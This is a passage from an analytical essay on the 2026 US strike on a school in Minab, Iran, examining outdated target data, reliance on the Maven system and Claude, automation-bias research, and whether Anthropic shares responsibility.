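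CNN reported that month, citing three sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to The New Arab, the warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets that prompted users to verify old intelligence again. The sources said commanders ignored them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If so, people overrode a software warning, which is almost the reverse of the explanation that emerged in September.

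### The UN mission and the Pentagon's review

The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the United States had acted "wilfully". The mission meant that US forces deliberately aimed at the building and were reckless about what it was, not that they knowingly attacked a school. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The passages Anzalone quotes do not mention AI. The mission cited civil society groups that blamed poor verification and outdated intelligence as the most likely cause, so it adds little independent evidence on that point.

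Two days later Bloomberg published an investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan summarised it in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, summarises what is evidently the same report and attributes it to "US media". Neither publisher is neutral, but their summaries agree on the main points, so Bloomberg very probably reported them. This agreement doesn't confirm the officials' account, because both summaries rely on the same article.

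The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. They said some people at CENTCOM had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on possible targets. Erfan writes that it did not do so for Minab. He adds that building and vetting lists of proposed targets, which used to take staff hours, took minutes with Maven.

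Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. After the strike, it added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers missed. Erfan thinks these features repair the gap that investigators had described. They suggest that Maven had previously lacked the check some officers expected, or performed it badly. But companies often add safeguards after accidents that someone else caused, so the change is not an admission of fault. Palantir's reply also doesn't address what it had told customers the software could do. If its trainers or salespeople had encouraged the officers' expectation, the company would bear some of the blame.

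AI was one cause among several, and the Pentagon had not blamed anyone, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is overstated. The Pentagon's spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the incident was still under investigation. The officials who did speak may also have had a motive to emphasize AI, since blaming misplaced trust in a contractor's product is more comfortable than blaming commanders who ignored a warning.

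Their statements are still compatible with the officials' view in March. The database was wrong long before the war, so new technology did not create the error. But people who might have corrected it could have left that to the software.

### The chain of error

Put together, the reports give this sequence:

1. The building belonged to the naval compound, and US intelligence recorded it as military.
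2. Iran turned it into a school and, between 2013 and 2016 according to the Times, fenced it off from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
3. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in the unconnected tool.
4. Officials reviewed the building several times, according to The Decoder's summary, but nobody corrected the target database. Responsibility for the entry probably lay with the Defense Intelligence Agency or CENTCOM's own intelligence staff.
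5. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one.
6. As the war approached, commanders bypassed the alerts about old intelligence, and some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to catch bad data.
7. CENTCOM officers produced coordinates from the old entry, someone approved the target, and the Navy fired. No civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site.

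The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the school had acquired its painted walls and football pitch, so their age alone would not explain the mistake. In that case, either someone studied them and failed to recognise a school, or nobody looked at them properly. But the figure could also be a mix-up with the age of the analyst's note, which was also seven years old.

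The database had been a known weakness for years. The military built its central system, MIDB, in the 1980s, and people still enter much of the data by hand. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The United States could therefore have made the same mistake without AI.

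The staff cuts probably removed a chance to catch the error, but they did not cause it. According to the AP, the cuts stopped one office's work on updating the "no-strike" lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined that office in 2024, said people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The school had been open for years before Hegseth took over. An adequate team might have found the error in time, but with thousands of sites to check, that is far from certain.

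It is also unclear how much checking the target received just before the war. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the attack, but nobody has established publicly whether that review included formal vetting. Three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

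Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of Project Maven, held the command responsible. He said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting was a neglected profession that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. His explanation fits the evidence well, though one would expect him to defend the technology he helped introduce.

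### Three claims about AI

People who blame AI for Minab may mean that AI picked the school, that AI failed to catch the error, or that people who relied on AI stopped checking for themselves.

There is very little evidence that AI picked the school. The false label came from old intelligence data, and officers created the coordinates. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. The best argument that AI did pick it is that Maven suggested and ranked targets before the war. One of the Post's sources also did not know whether the school was among the sites that planners added in the final weeks. The database had thousands of entries, so an old entry doesn't explain why the building was on the list for the first day, and ranking software could have moved it up. But Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz,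 and Trump had made Iran's navy a priority to keep it from disrupting trade, so planners had little need for an algorithm to suggest a naval base there.

Maven evidently did not prevent the strike, so in a loose sense it failed to catch the error. This was a malfunction only if Maven was supposed to check for such errors and had the data to do so. Palantir denies that it was responsible for finding faults in the intelligence. No one has reported whether Maven had access to the tool that held the analyst's note. If it did, it had both the false label and the correction, and missing the conflict between them would be a serious fault. Otherwise, it would have needed newer images or public sources to find the school.

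According to CNN, some software apparently did warn that the intelligence was old, which complicates this claim. The alerts may not have come from Maven, and they were much less useful than a message that this particular building looked like a school. A planner who sees the same warning on hundreds of entries may start to ignore it while still expecting a more sophisticated program to pick out the entries that matter. This explanation is a guess, but it would reconcile the July and September reports.

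The claim that reliance on AI displaced human checks has the best support, since it comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's review, but the public evidence is thin. It describes what some staff expected of Maven, but to show displacement, investigators would have to identify a check that people would otherwise have made. The closest evidence is that target preparation fell from hours to minutes. However, the pace of the first day, the loss of civilian-protection staff and the decision to bypass alerts would also have reduced checking, and the published accounts do not separate their effects.

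People also skipped such checks before they had AI. In 1999, as the Times recalled, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because of outdated maps. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens. Some officers at CENTCOM may have made the same assumption about Maven.

None of the published findings names Claude as a cause. The Times mentions it only to explain how the military's software works, and Erfan and CCTV name only Maven. Claude powered Maven's language features at the time, and finding contradictions between written intelligence reports is a natural task for a language model. Officers who expected Maven to notice inconsistencies may therefore have been relying on Claude without thinking of it by name. But software can flag an old date without a language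 model, and there is no public evidence that anyone asked Claude about the Minab site.

### The delayed inquiry

Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials in Bloomberg's September report. Within a week, the military had finished the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which also indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and other intelligence.

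Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected it was damage control. A year earlier, an assessment by the same agency had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and its director later lost his job. A US official said instead that the strike needed an independent inquiry, which replaced the third stage. That is reasonable, since the agency had supplied the faulty data and would have been judging its own work. But it doesn't explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews. They might have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid a similar mistake.

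A general from outside CENTCOM, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the independent inquiry and submitted a first version in April. CENTCOM held on to it. An official told CNN this was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. In May Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, told Congress that the case was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base, and promised to publish the findings when they were ready. By contrast, less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and described what happened.

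In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes on Iran and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. Six Democratic senators separately demanded an explanation of the strike. In June, senators from both parties tried to put pressure on Hegseth by restricting his travel funds. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (Associated Press, 2026) explains that a clause in the Senate's annual defence bill would let his office spend no more than a quarter of its travel money until he gave Congress the unredacted investigation and its supporting documents. The clause would bind him only if it became law.

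On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for a public, unclassified version of the findings within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September, Republican Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, noting in it that the strike came after Hegseth had moved to repeal the military's rules on protecting civilians.

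President Trump's position on the strike kept shifting. In June he said that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose, but that month he also doubted that the strike was American at all. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that there could ever be "a conclusive report". When the UN mission published its findings in September, the White House and the State Department rejected them.

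On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. According to Crust News' summary of the story, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the report had been almost finished for months. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 adds in *美國五角大樓擬將伊朗學校致命空襲調查報告推遲至中期選舉後* (2026) that lawmakers called the delay disgraceful. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the report, and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility for the strike.

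## How much a human final decision protects civilians

The military had already made the same defence as Amodei. On 11 March, CENTCOM commander Brad Cooper said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, but that a human always decided "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike" (Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026). A person presumably made that decision at Minab, and the missiles still hit a school. Which mistakes a person can prevent depends on the information they have when they decide.

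### What the reviewer needs

To stop a bad strike, a person needs time to examine the target, information from outside the file or system under review, and the authority and willingness to refuse. Authority is easy to overlook. On the night in 1999 when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts about the target. Someone asked him about collateral damage, he could not put a concern into words, and the strike went ahead. Baker tells this story in his Guardian essay, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, a former navy intelligence officer. The analyst was right to worry, but he had no better information to offer and apparently no power to stop the strike.

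*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises two tests that academics often use for human control, tracking and tracing. A system passes the tracking test if it responds to people's reasons for acting, and the tracing test if the person responsible understands it and can change what it does. Maven would probably pass the tracking test, since officers could decline a target, but it is less likely to pass the tracing test. If officials in the Pentagon's review were right that some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to catch outdated information, those staff may have misunderstood the system they were supervising.

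### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers. The wording dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it.

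The directive may not govern Maven, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Even if it applied, it would allow most of what Maven does. Under its definitions, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, ranks and points out targets while an operator chooses which to attack. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review that most autonomous weapons do.

The directive also aims mainly to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Minab was apparently a different kind of accident, because they meant to hit the building but were wrong about what it was. Better control over the missile would not have saved the pupils, although one could argue that nobody meant to target them.

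The law of war requires more. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law requires less of a soldier under fire than of staff preparing to strike a fixed building. Because the duty covers planners too, a commander's signature does not excuse them for skipping a check. Looking at a recent satellite picture was surely feasible for a building that had been in the database for years.

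### Experiments on aircraft and drones

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting. Pollsters ran it in 2022, when few people had used a language model, so it is now partly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. Participants gave an answer, then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random.

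People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those with a moderate background in AI seemed readiest to defer to an algorithm. Their predicted rate of changing answers on its advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. But the main measure counted every change of answer, including sensible ones, so it is not a measure of how often the algorithm misled people.

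Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to measuring that. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail for people to check the advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent.

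Those rates look low partly because they seem to include trials in which the algorithm was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for cadets. Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than overtrust. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because the 516 trials they count for cadets are about as many as all the easy rounds with an algorithm would produce. The count therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

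The cadets' better result is encouraging, but their military training may not explain it. They were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent, which is barely above chance, though their better result held after a statistical adjustment for this difference. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which is sensible. Officers at CENTCOM may likewise have trusted Maven because it was an established system.

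The cadet study's more important limit for Minab is that it tested whether people follow bad advice, but not whether they miss a problem because the software doesn't flag it, which is the error officials in the Pentagon's review described.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect in a task that allowed no checking. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried, listen to a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The robot, whose opinions were random, had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs.

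When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and 423 people online did so in 67.3 percent. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, worse than guessing, online.

Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but the time helped them little because the picture no longer contained the answer. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. But a reviewer with an hour to study a file that wrongly calls a school a military building is in much the same position in this one respect.

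### Experiments on doctors

The closest test of advice from a language model comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For one randomly chosen group, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's suggestions. About 70 percent of participants consulted the model, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The doctors' training and freedom to ignore the model did not fully protect them. An intelligence analyst reading Claude's summary of a report faces a similar risk, though the analyst can open the report itself.

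Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that can make people more prone to errors of this kind. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that deliberately built up the trust of 27 radiologists. A supposed AI classified the first ten mammograms correctly, then got 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent and 19.8 percent correctly.

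Giving people more time to decide may help less than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, and corrected a wrong one because of good advice in 29. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent, though this is only weak evidence because there were so few cases.

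Targeting staff differ from almost all these people. They train for the work, answer for the results and can ask for another picture, all of which should help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks that matched their jobs. But the radiologists were also experts doing their own work, and bad advice still misled them badly.

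In other ways targeting staff have a harder job than the participants in these experiments. In the aircraft, drone and mammogram experiments, the advice was wrong roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time. If only one entry in several hundred is wrong, a reviewer may approve good targets for days with no reason to suspect an error. The reviewer may also never learn which approvals were mistakes.

Soldiers might be warier of machines than civilians are, but people's own accounts of how far they trust machines are weak evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgment, and none mentioned following it blindly. However, people may defer to a machine without noticing, and a machine's moral judgment is easier to doubt than the label it gives a building.

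None of these percentages can be a forecast for CENTCOM. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says people also defer more to a machine's output when it is harder to verify independently.

### Seventy-two minutes per target

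US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, which makes careful review sound impossible. But reviewers can work in parallel. Fifty people working around the clock would have 50 times 86.4 seconds, or 72 minutes, for each target. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Pace | One target every | Time for each with 20 reviewers | Time for each with 50 reviewers |
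|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours, as on the first day in Iran | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 5,000 in 24 hours, the capacity Chang cited | 17 seconds | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 in one hour, a goal for Army exercises by 2024 | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 3 minutes |

The figure of 20 is the size of the targeting team in the Army's exercises. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, as CENTCOM does not appear to have published the real number. Keeping 50 people at work around the clock would take 100 people on 12-hour shifts. If an analyst, a lawyer and a planner had to approve each target in turn, each would have 24 minutes per target instead of 72. A single commander who personally approved every strike would have 86 seconds for each, working without a break.

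Reviewers probably saw many of the targets before the day of the strikes, which the reasoning above doesn't take into account. Albergotti's sources emphasised that analysts build target lists long before a war, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly the targets were reviewed. If the same 50 people had spent four working weeks on those 1,000 targets beforehand, at eight hours a day, they would have had eight hours for each. The school's entry had been in the database for much longer than four weeks. A shortage of time on 28 February might explain why nobody caught the error at the last moment, but it can't explain why nobody had caught it earlier.

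### Warnings about speed

Hamza Chaudhry warned in Manson and Chang's article that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" and that the larger scale of combat could lead to many more deaths. Deaths could rise with scale even if reviewers stay as careful as before. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, striking 5,000 targets instead of 1,000 means five mistakes instead of one.

Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, told a workshop at Stanford in early June that adding Claude to Maven could have unexpected effects and dilute the role of human judgment. AI is supposed to give people more time to decide, but Shanahan feared that "Type A" personalities in the military would use that time to make more decisions rather than better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. Neither he nor Chaudhry offered data, but CENTCOM's publicity emphasised how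 many targets its forces had hit, which fits Shanahan's concern.

Baker argued in the Guardian in March that the arguments about Claude were a distraction. In his view, the military had spent decades trying to remove delay from targeting, although delay gave people a chance to notice mistakes. Maven turned the stages of review into columns on a screen, which he thinks removed much of the hesitation and disagreement that used to occur between stages. He wrote that calling Minab an "AI problem" gives the people who made these choices "a place to hide".

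His best evidence predates Maven. In 2005 John Fyfe, an American air force officer, published a study of urgent air strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers ran some of the shifts. They worked more slowly than the Americans, under tighter rules, and often held an operation back. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The tighter rules may partly explain this, because they could have kept the British from approving the riskiest strikes. In the same war, Marc Garlasco ran what was then the fastest American targeting cycle and recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs landed where the crews aimed them, but none killed its intended target.

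Baker is less convincing on Iran. He writes that nobody was going to search for the school online at 1,000 decisions an hour, but that rate was a goal for exercises, and US forces struck about 42 targets an hour on the first day. In *Kill Chain*, an earlier version of the essay on his own site, he wrote that "Maven processed that list", meaning the database with the school's false entry. The Guardian version of the passage omits that sentence, and no public evidence establishes how Maven handled the entry. These problems don't undermine his broader argument, because a military can organise its checks badly with or without a language model.

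### The case for AI as a safeguard

Human review was never very reliable, and software could improve it. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that US officers estimate analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the intelligence their agencies typically collect. Software that reads the rest might find a note that contradicts a target's file. It could also compare every building on a target list with recent satellite pictures far faster than people could.

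People also reject correct information from machines. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgment instead.

Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic view. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice improved the odds of an accurate decision about tenfold, but wrong advice pushed accuracy well below what people achieved without help. Whether AI reduces mistakes overall therefore depends on how often it is right and how well people spot its errors, and no public figures exist for either in the Iran campaign.

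The benefit also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. They could assign the staff this frees to look for schools and hospitals near each target. But before this war, the Pentagon cut the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm.

Better design might help reviewers stay alert. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think about the decision before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment, but that experiment involved planning healthy meals, not military targeting. Having the AI explain itself is less promising, because explanations sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

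### When the reviewer reads the same record

Before the embassy strike in Belgrade, several reviews missed the error because each relied on the last. Lindsay calls this "circular reporting". The supporting documents accumulated and looked like independent confirmations, but they all repeated the same mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that software misses one false entry in ten, and that a human reviewer working alone also misses one in ten. If they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false entry in 100 will get past both. But if the reviewer sees only the record that misled the software, the reviewer will probably miss the same entries. About one false entry in ten will still get through, so the human approval will add almost no protection.

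At Minab, the record apparently listed the building as military. An officer with only that file could still have corrected some mistakes, such as coordinates that didn't match the description or a weapon too powerful for the site. If Claude had summarised the file wrongly, the officer could have found out by opening the original. The officer could also have decided the target was not worth attacking. But even a careful officer could not have learned about the school from a file that didn't mention it. Someone needed to check a recent satellite picture, an Iranian business listing or the note an analyst had made in 2019.

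The file probably did contain one useful clue, its age. A reviewer who sees that nobody has confirmed an entry for years can refuse to approve the strike until someone checks the site again, even without knowing it is a school. But this only works if commanders are willing to wait, even on the first day of a war. If CNN's sources were right about the bypassed alerts, the people in charge knew enough to order another check and decided to go ahead without one.

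## Whether a supplier shares responsibility

Amodei defended Anthropic's work for the military by arguing that a supplier should defer to the government on military operations and that stronger democracies deter aggression. Neither argument depends on what Claude did at Minab.

### The argument from deference

He gave the clearest version of the deference argument on 5 March, five days after the strike, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). Operational decisions were the military's role, he wrote, not that of any private company, and the two red lines concerned only "high-level usage areas". The argument runs roughly like this:

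1. Elected governments, and the commanders who answer to them, have the authority to decide on military operations.
2. A company that withholds its technology from an operation it dislikes takes part in that decision without having the authority.
3. General limits on types of use, agreed in advance, do not interfere with any particular operation.
4. A supplier may therefore set general limits but should not veto missions.

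Few people would want a software company to decide which wars the United States fights. Even *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), an Institute for Human Rights and Business commentary that asks much more of Anthropic, agrees that governments should make strategic decisions about war.

The Pentagon rejected the third premise. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said of the red lines that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei's distinction between a type of use and an operation seems sound, since the customer knows the terms before it signs. But the distinction would allow many more limits than Anthropic's two. For example, a rule against using Claude to prepare a target without a recent satellite picture would also restrict a type of use. Deference can explain why Anthropic did not ask the military to spare a particular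 building, but not why its red lines set no standard for checking targets.

The conclusion is also about who decides, which is separate from who is responsible. For example, a laboratory that mislabels a blood sample is responsible for that error even though it doesn't decide whether the surgeon operates.

The first premise depends on commanders answering to someone. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published its findings on the strike, and members of both parties in Congress had complained about how little they knew. That weakens the case for a supplier trusting the government to deal with mistakes, though it doesn't transfer the authority to Anthropic.

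In the same statement, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude "at nominal cost", with support from Anthropic's engineers, so that the military would not lose important tools during "major combat operations". He did not mention the school. He could have deferred to the military without making that offer, because a company can decline to serve a customer without claiming a say in its operations.

### The argument from deterrence

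In his February statement, Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. With the examples he gave Chang, the argument becomes:

1. States such as Russia and China are more likely to attack if they expect to win or to achieve surprise.
2. AI strengthens democracies' armed forces and helps them to see an attack coming.
3. Supplying AI to democracies therefore makes aggression less likely.
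4. The wars this prevents would do more harm than the military's mistakes and misuse of AI.
5. Supplying it is therefore good on balance.

Amodei's argument depends on the fourth premise, but he barely argued for it. The premise would be very hard to test, because nobody can count the wars that did not happen. Rivals may also respond by building more military AI of their own. Iran is an awkward example, since the United States and Israel started that war. Someone could reply that a display of strength in Iran deters China, but Amodei did not make that case in the broadcast.

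Scott Rutter, a retired army officer who commanded an infantry task force in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, makes a related argument in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He writes that if American companies withdraw from defence work, the work moves to foreign rivals or to domestic ones with weaker commitments. OpenAI completed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Rutter is probably right that a withdrawal by Anthropic alone would have changed little. But a supplier that stays is still responsible for what its product does, even if another company would have taken its place.

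Deterrence could justify selling Claude to the military, but it would not excuse Anthropic from following up on accidents. Similarly, a vaccine maker still has to investigate bad reactions even if the vaccine saves far more people than it harms.

### Three objections

The best-known accusation comes from Amnesty International USA. Amanda Klasing, its director for government relations, said in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that Amodei had admitted not knowing whether or how the military used Claude to select targets, but "was quick to shift blame to the military, in particular to an unnamed 'human'".

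Klasing put most of the blame on the military. She said that the Pentagon had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, whether or not it had used AI, and that it should have known the building was a school. Amodei can fairly reply that he blamed the same people. Her objection is stronger as a complaint about what he left out, because he shifted the question to the military and offered nothing from Anthropic's side. The word "unnamed" also matters, because one good reason to insist that a human make the final decision is that someone can then be held responsible, and the Pentagon has not publicly identified anyone who approved the strike.

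Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote *There are no heroes in commercial AI* before the interview. In it, he praised Amodei's stand on the red lines but pointed out that the Pentagon was using Claude for targeting before the dispute and continued to do so afterwards, "presumably with Anthropic's consent". He also argued that a human in the loop is "not magic", because people who must check many plausible suggestions quickly will come to trust them too much.

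Anthropic's statements support Marcus on consent. Amodei had listed operational planning among the military's uses of Claude and promised to keep supplying it during the war. The reply is that Anthropic never claimed to oppose targeting, so it broke no promise. But Marcus's point does undercut Amodei's argument when he cites the fight with the Pentagon in the interview, because that fight was about other uses.

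Marcus has weaker evidence for his suggestion that Claude may well have selected the school. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who thought it "fairly likely" that Claude played a role because the strike came on the first day, when Maven's suggestions were fresh. Later reporting on the old database entry makes that inference less persuasive. Marcus also cites a mock-up of the situation in which Claude made a very similar error. That is a reason to test Claude on such tasks, but it can't show what happened in February.

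Vijay Prashad, an Indian historian, made a broader argument in ScheerPost on the same day as Amnesty's statement. An engineer builds the tool, a contractor integrates it, an analyst reviews the output, an officer authorises the strike and a politician approves the war, and in the end "everyone participates, and no one is accountable". He asked what oversight means if a company can't determine how a customer used its technology in a military operation. (Early in the article he writes that the United States used AI in this strike, but later he says its role remains unclear, which is the better summary.)

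One reasonable reply to Prashad is that a company able to read targeting requests in wartime would be a security risk and would come close to the operational role that Amodei said no company should have. Someone else, such as an inspector within the government, could do the monitoring. But Anthropic would then have to admit that its red lines on classified networks depend on the customer's word, which Amodei did not tell Chang. Even in a long chain of people, each can still answer for their own part, as long as someone records who did what.

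### The case against blaming AI at all

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, published the best argument for the opposite view on the legal site Lawfare, a week before Chang recorded the interview. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) argues that the Pentagon's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets is what matters, whether or not AI was part of it. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, long before Claude existed. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

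She argues that the Pentagon knew how to reduce such errors. It published a plan in 2022, hired about 166 people to carry it out, and then scrapped the work under Hegseth. She thinks blaming the technology would be a mistake because it would leave that process in place.

Crootof's account fits what is publicly known about Minab better than any account centred on Claude. But responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so the Pentagon's large share does not clear everyone else, and Crootof does not say that it does. She calls private companies a "structurally insufficient check" because their incentives are to promote their products and because the government shields contractors from product liability. Taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects instead. She credits Anthropic for saying publicly that its product was not fit for autonomous weapons. That makes it harder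 to understand why the company said so little about how reliable Claude was for finding targets.

### What the law says

A state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces, whatever software they used, and owes reparation for the harm. But a reasonable mistake about a target is not a breach, and as Crootof points out, the victim of a lawful accident has no right to anything.

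Whether Minab was an accident in this sense depends on what the military knew or should have known. Woodcock and Dorsey argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that relying on information known to be outdated is closer to recklessness. They cite a Sky documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said staff had routinely warned their superiors about outdated records. Internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but he said many went much longer without revalidation and the leadership found this acceptable. This is one man's account, though it agrees with earlier reports about the database.

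AI could even make the legal standard stricter. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that when technology makes an extra precaution feasible, an armed force may have to take it. If Maven could have compared the database with recent pictures, the Pentagon would find it harder to argue that it had no practical way to check.

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable if subordinates under his effective control committed crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to prevent or punish them. (Some courts use a slightly narrower test than "should have known".) This requires an underlying crime. Crootof writes that nobody should be criminally liable if nobody acted wilfully, but the UN mission counted recklessness about the building as wilful. How a court resolves that disagreement could decide whether any officer is guilty, but it doesn't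 affect Amodei, because he commanded no one involved.

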